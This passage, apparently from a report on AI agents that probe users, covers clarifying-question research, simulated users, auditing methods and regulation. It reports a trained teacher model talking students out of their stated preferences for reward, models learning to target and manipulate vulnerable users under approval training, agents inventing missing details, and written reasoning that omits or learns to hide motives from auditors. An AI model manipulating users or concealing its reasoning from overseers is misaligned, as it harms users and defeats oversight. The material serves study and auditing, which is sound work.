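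The teaching experiment by Wan and colleagues doesn't appear to meet this condition. They rewarded the plain increase in accuracy, multiplied by 9, and describe no step that subtracts the bonus at the end. If the direct flight cost only €100 and every traveller wanted it, asking about speed and price would have a burden of 0.5 and no benefit, but would earn the assistant a bonus of 9 × 0.45 = 4.05. If the final potential were zero, the last turn would subtract the 4.05, and the question would lower the total by 0.5.

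In this experiment, the bonus may have helped because it changed the goal. The ordinary reward didn't depend on what kind of teaching the student preferred, so a bonus that left the best policy unchanged would have done little to make the model adapt to the student, except where adapting raised the ordinary reward.

Eck and colleagues designed their version for planners that look only a few steps ahead. In their test, the agent gains 10 points for collecting a good rock, loses 10 for a bad one and gains 10 for leaving the area. A short-sighted planner tends to leave early. It earned much more of the original reward when a potential discouraged it from leaving before it was sure about the rocks. Such a bonus could also help a travel assistant that can't plan ten trips ahead. But the guarantee requires the last potential to be zero, and in a short plan that would remove the hint about what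 comes after the plan ends. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit as plans get longer.

### A teacher that talked students out of their preferences

In the teaching task, a language model taught simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. Another language model compared pairs of conversations and judged which adapted better to the student and, separately, which was better overall. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against ordinary training on whole conversations.

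| Bonus | Adapted better: all students | Adapted better: stories | Adapted better: hands-on | Better conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in accuracy | 75% | 94% | 57% | 40% |
| Improvement in log accuracy | 74% | 95% | 54% | 58% |
| Level of accuracy | 63% | 67% | 60% | 41% |
| Level of certainty | 48% | 0.5% | 96% | 65% |

Rewarding the level of accuracy made conversations longer, as the arithmetic predicts. Rewarding certainty had a worse effect. This bonus is based on entropy, so a teacher earns it by being sure of a student's type, even if the teacher is wrong. The model learned to push every student towards hands-on activities. When one student said "I love stories and games", the teacher replied that it preferred hands-on learning too and proposed experiments, which the student accepted. The reward encouraged this reactivity because changing what the student said was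 an easy way to become certain.

The same teacher also had the best score for general quality when compared with ordinary training. Therefore, a developer who checked only whether the conversations were clear and enthusiastic might have chosen the model that ignored half its students' preferences.

Wan and colleagues also built an exercise task, in which an adviser picks one of eight suggestions, such as a team sport or yoga at home. Each simulated user has 20 attributes, five of which determine the right suggestion. A script that asked up to five fixed questions succeeded 88% of the time, which shows that the task can be solved by asking. The researchers report no results on this task for a model trained with the curiosity reward, so the evidence for the reward comes from one other task, with two types of student.

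### Learning to recover what a request leaves out

A developer can avoid user types by starting with a complete request and hiding part of it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did this with detailed descriptions of photographs. They removed 1 to 15 details from each description and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. An assistant asked a simulated user questions and then wrote its own full description. Its reward was the share of hidden details in this description.

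For each request, the researchers ran 32 conversations and rewarded each one only for doing better than the group's average. If the assistant guessed in every conversation that the sky was blue, that detail gave none of them an advantage. The training therefore favoured questions that uncovered something the assistant couldn't guess.

Training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question per detail. Without questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%. Training didn't make the assistant better at guessing, so the improvement must have come from asking better questions.

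In a study with 76 people, each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The similarity of their descriptions to the original also improved about twice as much by the end. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and the exchanges contained more text overall (267 words against 195), so counting questions alone would exaggerate how much effort people saved.

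The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had a definite answer. The study therefore can't show how the trained assistant would treat someone without one, such as a traveller who hasn't decided how much comfort is worth.

When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. This is unsurprising, because during training they always asked a fixed number of questions or continued until the user gave up, so they never practised deciding whether another question was worthwhile.

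### Asking, relaxing a requirement or acting

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision with problems that have provably correct answers. If one action is acceptable whatever the missing information is, the model should act. If each possibility has an acceptable action but no single action suits them all, it should ask. If no action meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them. For example, a travel assistant should book the €100 direct flight that everyone wants, ask whether speed or price matters more if the two flights differ in both, and suggest travelling on Friday if every Thursday flight is full.

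The 4,320 problems covered allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments and matching people with each other. They came in similar-looking pairs, with one problem where the model should act and one where it should intervene. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of problems, and 303 of its 321 errors were on problems where it should simply have acted. The same was true of 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Both models were good at detecting missing information but less good at recognizing when it didn't matter.

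The models made some of their mistakes because they hadn't worked through the possibilities. On half the problems, the researchers specified the exact answer format and told the models to write out supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and from 85.7% to 94.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. Specifying the format raised accuracy somewhat, and writing out the evidence raised it further.

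Models seem to err in the opposite direction when carrying out a task, and ask too little. In the 156 invented scenarios of *DelegationBench* (2026), every model tested stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging what it should do. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier research in which ten models asked too little, especially in longer conversations, and agents with tools made up missing details. A travel assistant might therefore recommend asking about a refund when someone describes the case, but buy the ticket without asking when it has the booking page open.

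In the planning tasks of *From Questions to Decisions*, agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of those that wouldn't. Models may ask too often in one setting and too seldom in another, but in both they are poor at judging whether a question could change the decision. Training them to ask more or fewer questions wouldn't fix this.

Developers also need to measure the burden of asking, because a model can reach the right answer after many useless questions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) reports that some models with reasonable success rates scored badly once needless turns counted against them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited eight models to between one and three questions in customer-service tasks. The limits reduced the estimated burden on users by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94%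 of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. For the same burden on users, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much from their questions as the others.

### Simulated users are too helpful

Training can require hundreds of thousands of conversations, so developers use language models in place of people. These simulated users usually answer every question fully, however many the agent asks. An agent trained with them can learn to act as if questions never bother people and answers are always complete.

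In *From Questions to Decisions*, 19 people worked with agents that had proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, the people left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user.

Training agents with less helpful simulated users hasn't been a good remedy so far. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, randomly deleted sentences from simulated users' replies. A model trained on complete replies solved 53.9% of customer-service tasks when replies were complete, but only 41.2% when about 40% of the sentences were missing. Standard training with incomplete replies didn't reliably help. On another set of tasks, telling models that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but hardly changed their success rate.

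The agent did improve when it had to write down what the task needed, what was missing and how it was trying to find out. The researchers then compared turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation. A turn earned extra credit if its conversation went better than average from that point on, whereas standard training gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. When replies were incomplete, this method raised a small model's success rate on booking tasks from 72.0% to 76.8%.

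Impatience has also been hard to simulate. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one assistant with simulated users who stopped answering at an unpredictable point. It recovered 65.9% of the hidden details from such users, while an assistant trained with patient users recovered 69.1%. In the human study, people also gave fewer answers to the better assistant, which the simulation hadn't predicted. The researchers suggest that people stop when they feel they have said enough. If so, simulated users should stop answering sooner when the questions are useless, instead of after a random number of questions.

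### Curiosity about the wrong things

A reward for learning about users teaches an agent to find out whatever the developers included in the hidden state. The simulated people in the exercise task have a religion, political views and a gender identity, none of which affects which exercise is right for them. A reward for guessing the whole profile would teach the adviser to ask about all three.

Wan and colleagues avoided this by defining a user's type as the exercise strategy that suits them best. The agent then gets no reward for learning about someone's politics unless that helps predict the strategy. A travel company could likewise reward its assistant for identifying the right flight rather than for describing the traveller accurately. But income may well predict the right flight, so the company would still have to subtract the burden of disclosing it from the reward or forbid the question.

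The reward used by Pranav M R and colleagues is less selective because it counts all hidden details equally. That does little harm when the details are the colour of a car or the position of a cat. But if a company trained an assistant this way on complete customer records, the assistant would get the same reward for extracting a date of birth as for learning the destination.

### Training on approval

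Developers can also reward a model when users approve of its replies, for example by pressing thumbs-up. They then don't have to define what the model should learn, but this method also rewards the model for finding users whose approval it can win dishonestly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately.

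Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of users are vulnerable to manipulation. An honest reply pleases 80% of vulnerable and other users alike, while a manipulative reply pleases every vulnerable user but only 20% of the others. A model that is always honest gets 80% approval, one that manipulates everyone gets 21.6%, and one that manipulates only vulnerable users gets 80.4%. A developer watching the average would barely notice the difference between 80% and 80.4%, but approval in conversations with vulnerable users rises by 20 percentage points. Training therefore rewards the model for learning to identify these users, which it could do by asking a friendly question about someone's worries.

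Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad replies. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

About six months later, OpenAI had to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, which it had trained partly on users' ratings. That episode confirmed that training on users' approval can be harmful outside a simulation. But the model flattered people in general, so the targeting of vulnerable users is still a laboratory finding, from models much weaker than today's. More capable models are probably better at recognising vulnerable users, though they may also be better at recognising that they shouldn't exploit them.

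### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution for its Claude models. The two companies largely agree on clarifying questions. The first Model Spec made asking them "when necessary" a default, according to Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. Anthropic, in the constitution it published in January 2026, tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a reply can hold up a long task, Claude should also look for ways to continue, such as making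 choices that are easy to reverse.

Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a general rule to protect privacy and a ban on helping with targeted political manipulation, both from an earlier Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 2026 revision has new guidance on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. That guidance mostly concerns passive inference. Anthropic doesn't allow businesses to use Claude to illegally collect data from their own users.

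To discourage manipulation, OpenAI relies partly on honesty and on a value it calls human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, it should take that as a warning sign.

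These principles don't settle when a model may test people through its actions. Suppose the travel assistant lists the fast flight first to see whether the user takes it. The list contains no false statement, and the assistant isn't trying to change what the user wants. The advice to ask about ambiguous requests doesn't cover whether the assistant may run this test instead. Anthropic's warning sign helps somewhat, because the assistant can consider whether it would be comfortable explaining the order. But it might be comfortable explaining each test and still build up a profile that the user would object to. This is a hard case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so teach little about such cases.

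These documents also guide only the model's own choices. If a separate bandit algorithm orders the flights, or an A/B test decides which version of the model a traveller gets, the traveller is in an experiment that the model didn't choose and may have no information about.

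## Reviewing and auditing probes

Enforcing a limit on probing requires being able to tell when an agent has probed, and a single action rarely shows this. If the travel assistant lists the fast flight first, the user sees the same screen whether the assistant is testing their taste, sorting flights by departure time or earning a commission. Ward and colleagues' test for whether the assistant is probing depends on what it would have done if it could have learned the same thing another way. An auditor therefore has to run the agent again under changed conditions, or find other evidence of what it would have done.

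### Removing the reward for information

Rerunning an agent is easiest when it has a separate reward for information, as Sadigh and colleagues' robot car does. The auditor restores the car's situation, including its belief about the driver and any random numbers its optimiser used, then deletes the information term and reruns the planner. Suppose a nudge gains 0.21 bits and lowers the driving reward by 1, or 0.1 after weighting. The nudge scores 0.11 with the information term and −0.1 without it, while staying in the lane scores 0 either way. The car stays in its lane on the rerun, so it originally nudged in order to learn.

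This test can miss a probe that the agent had a second reason to make, such as the earlier offer of a flight with only two seats left. The agent would still make that offer if the auditor removed only the information or only the benefit of securing a seat, but not if the auditor removed both. The auditor therefore has to remove the benefits in combination as well as one at a time.

Some planners, such as Hu and Fisac's, have no separate probing term to delete because they probe only because they expect to make better decisions later. The auditor can make such a planner assume it will learn nothing from the person's reaction. In the travel example, the offer is worth 7.5 points if the assistant can use the reaction and 4 if it can't, while booking at once is worth 5 either way. If the assistant switches from offering to booking, it was probing. The auditor should remove only what the agent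 expects to learn from this one reaction. An assistant might reserve a refundable seat because it expects the user's calendar to settle the date tomorrow, and it would drop that sensible plan if it expected to learn nothing from any source.

A language-model agent doesn't calculate its actions from a formula that an auditor can edit. Developers may have trained it with a bonus for learning about users, as Wan and colleagues did, but the bonus shaped the model during training and isn't used in conversations. Removing its effect would mean training another model, which might differ in many other ways. Instructing the model not to be curious isn't equivalent, because it might also stop asking questions it needs to ask.

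### Paired tests

Auditors can keep the model fixed and vary the simulated users it talks to. In a paired test of a booking assistant, two users have the same history and send the same first message, but one prefers speed and the other a low price. The assistant can't tell them apart yet, so its first reply should be much the same for both. If it later treats them differently, something in their replies revealed their preferences. To find out which reply it was, the auditor can swap the two users' replies to one message at a time and see when the bookings swap too.

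This shows that the assistant used a reaction, which it might also do after passive inference. An assistant that sorts flights by departure time and notices which one the user picks would produce the same result. To test the motive, the auditor needs a second version of the conversation in which the assistant will learn the preference whatever it does. For example, a note could tell the assistant that the user's preference will arrive right after it shows the list. Suppose past bookings make a low price slightly more likely, the fast flight leaves first, and four assistants order the list for different reasons:

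| Reason for the order | No extra information | Preference will arrive after the list | User known to prefer a low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure time | Fast first | Fast first | Fast first |
| Best guess about the user | Cheap first | Cheap first | Cheap first |
| Commission, unless the user is sure to refuse | Fast first | Fast first | Cheap first |
| Testing the user | Fast first | Cheap first | Cheap first |

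Only the assistant that is testing the user changes its order when it is due to receive the user's preference. If the auditor instead told each assistant the preference, as in the last column, the assistant seeking a commission would look as if it had been probing.

Language models' answers also vary from run to run. If an assistant puts the fast flight first in 70% of ordinary runs and 50% of runs with the note, the auditor needs about 90 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The model may ignore the note, or recognise that the users are simulated and behave better than usual. A paired test covers only the traits the auditor thought to vary, so a test of speed and price can't reveal that the assistant asks friendly questions to find out who is lonely.

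### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language-model agents write out some reasoning before they act. If an assistant writes, "I'll show the direct flight first to see whether they mind the price," that is strong evidence of a probe. An auditor can search thousands of conversations for such sentences.

If the reasoning contains no such sentence, that is much weaker evidence that the assistant wasn't probing. A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer, and a model that learned in training to ask about people's worries may do so without writing down why. If developers penalise a model for writing about testing users, it may learn to keep testing them without writing about it.

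A stated reason may also have had no effect. To check, the auditor can delete the sentence that gives the reason and let the model continue from that point. If the model puts the fast flight first just as often, the sentence probably didn't decide the order, though the model may have reached the same conclusion again without writing it down. Written reasoning may be most useful for suggesting which traits to vary in a paired test.

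### What a log should contain

Auditors would have less to reconstruct if the agent recorded its probes as it made them. The entry below uses the earlier example in which a question would be a heavy burden because the user is driving.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent was unsure of | Whether the user prefers speed or a low price (50% each) |
| Options considered, with net value | Book at once (5), ask (7), offer the fast flight first (7.5) |
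| Expected burden | 1 for the offer, 2.5 for the question |
| What it learned | The user declined, so the probability of "low price" rose to 89% |
| How it used this | Booked the cheap flight; saved the preference for ranking later flights |

The agent should record the first three items before the user reacts, because afterwards it could make almost any action look justified. A language model may also invent its estimates, so the software around it should store the messages themselves, any alternative replies the model drafted, and whatever it saved to memory.

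Auditors need many log entries to tell whether the agent's estimates were reasonable. Suppose the agent predicted that 20% of users who prefer a low price would accept the fast flight, and later bookings suggest that 70% of them did. The agent has then been misreading acceptances, as in the earlier example of the faulty user model. The log should also include some occasions when the agent could have probed but didn't, so that auditors can compare them with the probes.

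The agent has to update the last item every time it uses the information again. A user who agreed to tests that improve flight rankings may not object to the entry above, but they would object if the company used the same refusal six months later to decide what fare to quote them.

The EU AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep automatic logs. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed this requirement to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The logs must help trace what a system did, but they don't have to record what an action was meant to reveal about a person.

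A detailed log of probes is sensitive. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn in *Designing Loyalty* that an agent with access to many of a person's services can infer health problems, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status that the person never disclosed. A log of probes could collect all these guesses in one place. The company can store them separately from people's names, record who reads them and delete them after a fixed period. But if it deletes them early, an auditor can't find out how the company used an answer a year later. Users should be able to see their own entries, although someone who reads "probably short of money" may start to behave differently, which is another form of reactivity.

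### Audits by matched users

People outside a company usually can't rerun its agent or read its logs, and companies publish little that would help them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, at the end of 2025, 25 of 30 leading agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had none from outside testers. Outsiders can still compare how an agent treats matched users, who make the same request at the same time and are alike in everything else the auditor can control. The investigators of Instacart's prices did this with volunteers.

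It is hard for an auditor to tell a test from ordinary variation. Suppose half of all searches show the fast flight first. The company may have split its users into two groups, or the order may change from one search to the next because seats sell out and servers update at different moments. Repeated searches can separate these explanations. If the order is random each time, a user has a 1 in 16 chance of seeing the same order in all five of their searches, and the chance that two users both do is 1 in 256. If the split is fixed, each user's order would stay the same. So if two users each see an unchanging order across five searches, that is fairly good evidence that the order isn't changing at random, and ten such users would leave almost no doubt. The auditor would still have to rule out lasting differences between the users, such as the phones they use, before concluding that it was a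 test.

Smaller differences require many more people. Suppose the auditor gives one group of accounts a history of cheap bookings, to see whether this raises the share of searches that show the fast flight first from 50% to 60%. An 80% chance of detecting this takes about 385 independent searches per group. Forty users with ten searches each would provide 400, but searches by the same user tend to resemble each other. The number of independent searches they are worth is

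n_eff = n · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of users, m is the number of searches each of them makes, and ρ is the correlation between searches by the same user. If ρ is 0.3, the 400 searches are worth only 108. Forty users could never provide more than the equivalent of 133, however often they searched, so the auditor would need about 140 users in each group with ten searches each.

An agent that adapts to each user is harder to audit because it learns from every search, so repeating a search doesn't repeat the same conditions. The auditor needs new accounts that follow a script. Half the accounts could accept the same first offer and half could refuse it. Any later difference between the two groups beyond ordinary variation would show that the agent had used the reaction. Auditors should also decide in advance what to compare. If they check 20 features of the service at the 5%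 level, they can expect about one false alarm even if the company runs no tests.

Comparing matched users can show that an agent treated people differently, but usually not why. The company's own data would help. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers studying risks to society can, with a national regulator's approval, request data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, list A/B test results among the data they can request. Researchers can also ask for individual users' histories, which could expose an agent on a large booking site that probes one user at a time. This right to request data wouldn't cover a small travel company, and it doesn't restrict probing.

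### The US Common Rule

The Common Rule is the main American standard for research on people. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains that it governs research supported by federal agencies, mainly through ethics boards called institutional review boards. It normally doesn't cover experiments that a company funds itself, such as the one in which Facebook altered people's News Feeds. States can go further. A 2002 Maryland law applies the federal standard to research in the state regardless of who funds it.

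Even with federal money, the rule probably wouldn't cover an assistant that tests one traveller to choose that traveller's flight. Reordering a list of flights could count as an intervention, which under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. But the activity also has to be research, which the regulations define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", according to the University of Portland's *Research*. Learning that one user likes direct flights doesn't produce generalizable knowledge. If the company pools many users' reactions to learn how travellers respond, the same test comes much closer to research.

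In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor argues that regulators should update the definition of experimentation to cover digital and data-driven testing. Such experiments no longer have clear boundaries or a single visible group of subjects, and people often don't know they are taking part. Probing by an AI agent fits this description well. But a definition that covered every system that learns from people's reactions would also include an assistant that asks whether a traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat. A workable rule would have to exempt probes that are as easy to recognise and decline as a plain question.

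### Manipulation and testing under the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to companies of any size, whether or not anyone is doing research. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A similar ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

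The ban covers a system's effects as well as its objective, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the agent was trying to learn something. But it also requires significant harm, which excludes most probes. If the travel assistant lies about the last seat and the user pays €50 too much, the harm is probably too small. An agent that probes users to find out who is desperate and then sells them a ruinous loan would be a much stronger case.

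The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the ban began, found that no authority had announced action under Article 5. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment and that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so companies can't be sure where the limit is.

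Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act come closer to the rules for medical research. Under Article 60, a company that wants to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before launch must submit a plan to the authorities and register the test. If they don't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more.

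The EU AI Act's *Article 61* requires the company to get people's informed consent before a real-world test. The company must explain the test's nature, aims, length and possible inconvenience, and how to have the system's decisions reversed or disregarded. People may leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and they receive a copy of their dated consent. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60* includes an exception for some police tests that would not work if people were asked for consent. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026), the amended testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

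These are strong protections, but they wouldn't cover the travel assistant, because booking flights isn't a high-risk use. They also cover only tests before launch. Article 61 requires a company to get consent from real job applicants before testing an unreleased automated interviewer on them, but not before running an A/B test of two versions once the product is on the market.

Consent rules are hard to apply to self-driving cars. The 2026 amendment lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as cars, under conditions that include informed consent from the "subjects". A subject is a person who participates in the test, and it isn't clear whether this includes the driver in the next lane. If it does, the company needs consent it has no practical way to get; otherwise, the rule protects the passenger but not the driver the car is nudging.

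### The DETOUR Act and rules on individual prices

The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (DETOUR Act), a 2023 bill that never became law, would have set rules for experiments by online services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period. A company would have needed users' express consent to divide them into groups for covered research, and accepting terms of service wouldn't have counted. The company would also have had to tell people about the research at least every 90 days, let them opt out, and set up a review board with the power to reject experiments. The Record's *Senators take another shot at cracking down on ‘dark patterns’* reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced earlier bills in 2019 and 2021. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists the 2023 version as defunct.

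Covered research meant behavioural or psychological experiments with interventions designed to alter or manipulate users' emotions. Facebook's experiment fits that definition well, but a test of flight orders would not. Suppose an agent tries to make one user feel guilty to see whether that speeds up a booking. The company would have had to disclose the research and submit it to the board, but the consent rule might not have applied because the company hadn't divided anyone into groups. A separate clause banned interfaces that impair people's choices in order to obtain their data. It might have covered a chatbot that makes up a story to win sympathy and draw out personal details.

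Warner's newer proposal, the AI AGENT Act, fits individual probes better. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that it would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and prohibit an agent from benefiting its provider to the user's detriment. The Act was still a discussion draft in August 2026. The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, but its AI cases have mostly concerned false advertising claims, and it is unclear how it would treat an agent that quietly favours its provider.

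Laws on personalised pricing apply to some probes because of how a company uses the answer. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell customers when an automated system has personalised a price. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires a notice when an algorithm has set a price using the customer's personal data. Neither law bans personalised pricing. If the travel assistant raises a price because a user has replied eagerly, the New York law might require a notice. The EU rule could require one for a hotel room but not for a flight, because it excludes passenger transport. A purely random price test uses nobody's personal data, so these laws may not apply until the company uses the results to set prices for individuals.

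The following table applies these rules to four probes by a private company's travel assistant. It leaves out the Common Rule and the consent rules for real-world testing because they would not apply to any of the four.

| Probe of one user | EU AI Act, Article 5 | Price notices | DETOUR Act, if passed | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the fast flight first to see the reaction | No | No | No | Probably not |
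| Falsely says one seat is left | Only if significant harm is likely | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Raises the fare after an eager reply | Unlikely | Possibly in New York, not in the EU | No | Unclear |
| Invents a sympathetic story to draw out worries | Only if significant harm is likely | No | Possibly | Possibly |

The existing rules apply because of a lie, a price or a harm, and not simply because the agent was trying to learn something about the user. This makes enforcement easier, because a regulator can punish a false claim about seats without proving what the company wanted to find out. But it leaves a gap for a series of individually harmless probes whose combined results are revealing. EU data protection law partly fills this gap by limiting how companies may use personal data, including the conclusions they draw about people.

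### Company review boards

Where no law requires a review, a company can set up its own board. Facebook announced an internal review process for research in 2014, after protests over its experiment on emotions. An internal board can see confidential plans and stop a harmful test before it reaches anyone. It also knows the product well enough to notice, for example, that a cancelled booking would be far worse for someone travelling to a funeral.

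But the company appoints and pays the board, and can ignore its decisions unless they are binding. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. The DETOUR Act would have given the board a veto and required the company to tell the FTC who was on the board, what it paid them and what conflicts of interest they had. Outside members would also help, if the company couldn't remove them for decisions it disliked.

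A board also can't examine every probe. An assistant that probes a million users three times a day makes three million probes daily. The board can approve a range of probes, with limits on burden and rules for when the agent must stop, and inspect a random sample of the log. If one probe in 1,000 breaks the rules, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If only one in a million does, the same sample will almost certainly include none, even though the assistant makes about three such probes a day. User complaints and automatic searches for known warning signs would have to catch these rare cases.

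### Public registers

A public register would let outsiders check what a company is testing. The EU AI Act requires companies to register real-world tests of high-risk systems, but only the authorities can see the entries unless the company agrees to publish them. The Act's *Annex IX* requires each entry to include an identification number, contact details, a brief description of the system, a summary of the test plan, and whether the company has suspended or ended the test. Companies must keep the entries up to date. Participants receive the identification number when they consent, but they normally can't look up the entry and have to ask the company for more information.

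With a public register, auditors would know where to send their matched users, and companies would find it harder to quietly drop a test after it had harmed people. The register could also show that several companies were probing the same group, which no single company's board would notice. But a register doesn't stop a probe by itself, and an entry describes the plan, which may differ from what the agent does. Companies would also object that competitors could read about their next product.

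If an agent probes one user at a time, the company could publish a register entry for each kind of probe, listing its purpose, the traits it may reveal, its limits and the number of people affected. Publishing every small variation would produce millions of entries that nobody would read. An entry might say that the assistant varies the order of flights to learn whether users prefer speed or a low price, does so at most once a day and never changes the fares. If advance notice would spoil a test, the company could file the entry with a regulator beforehand and publish it when the test ended, though this, like debriefing, couldn't replace consent.
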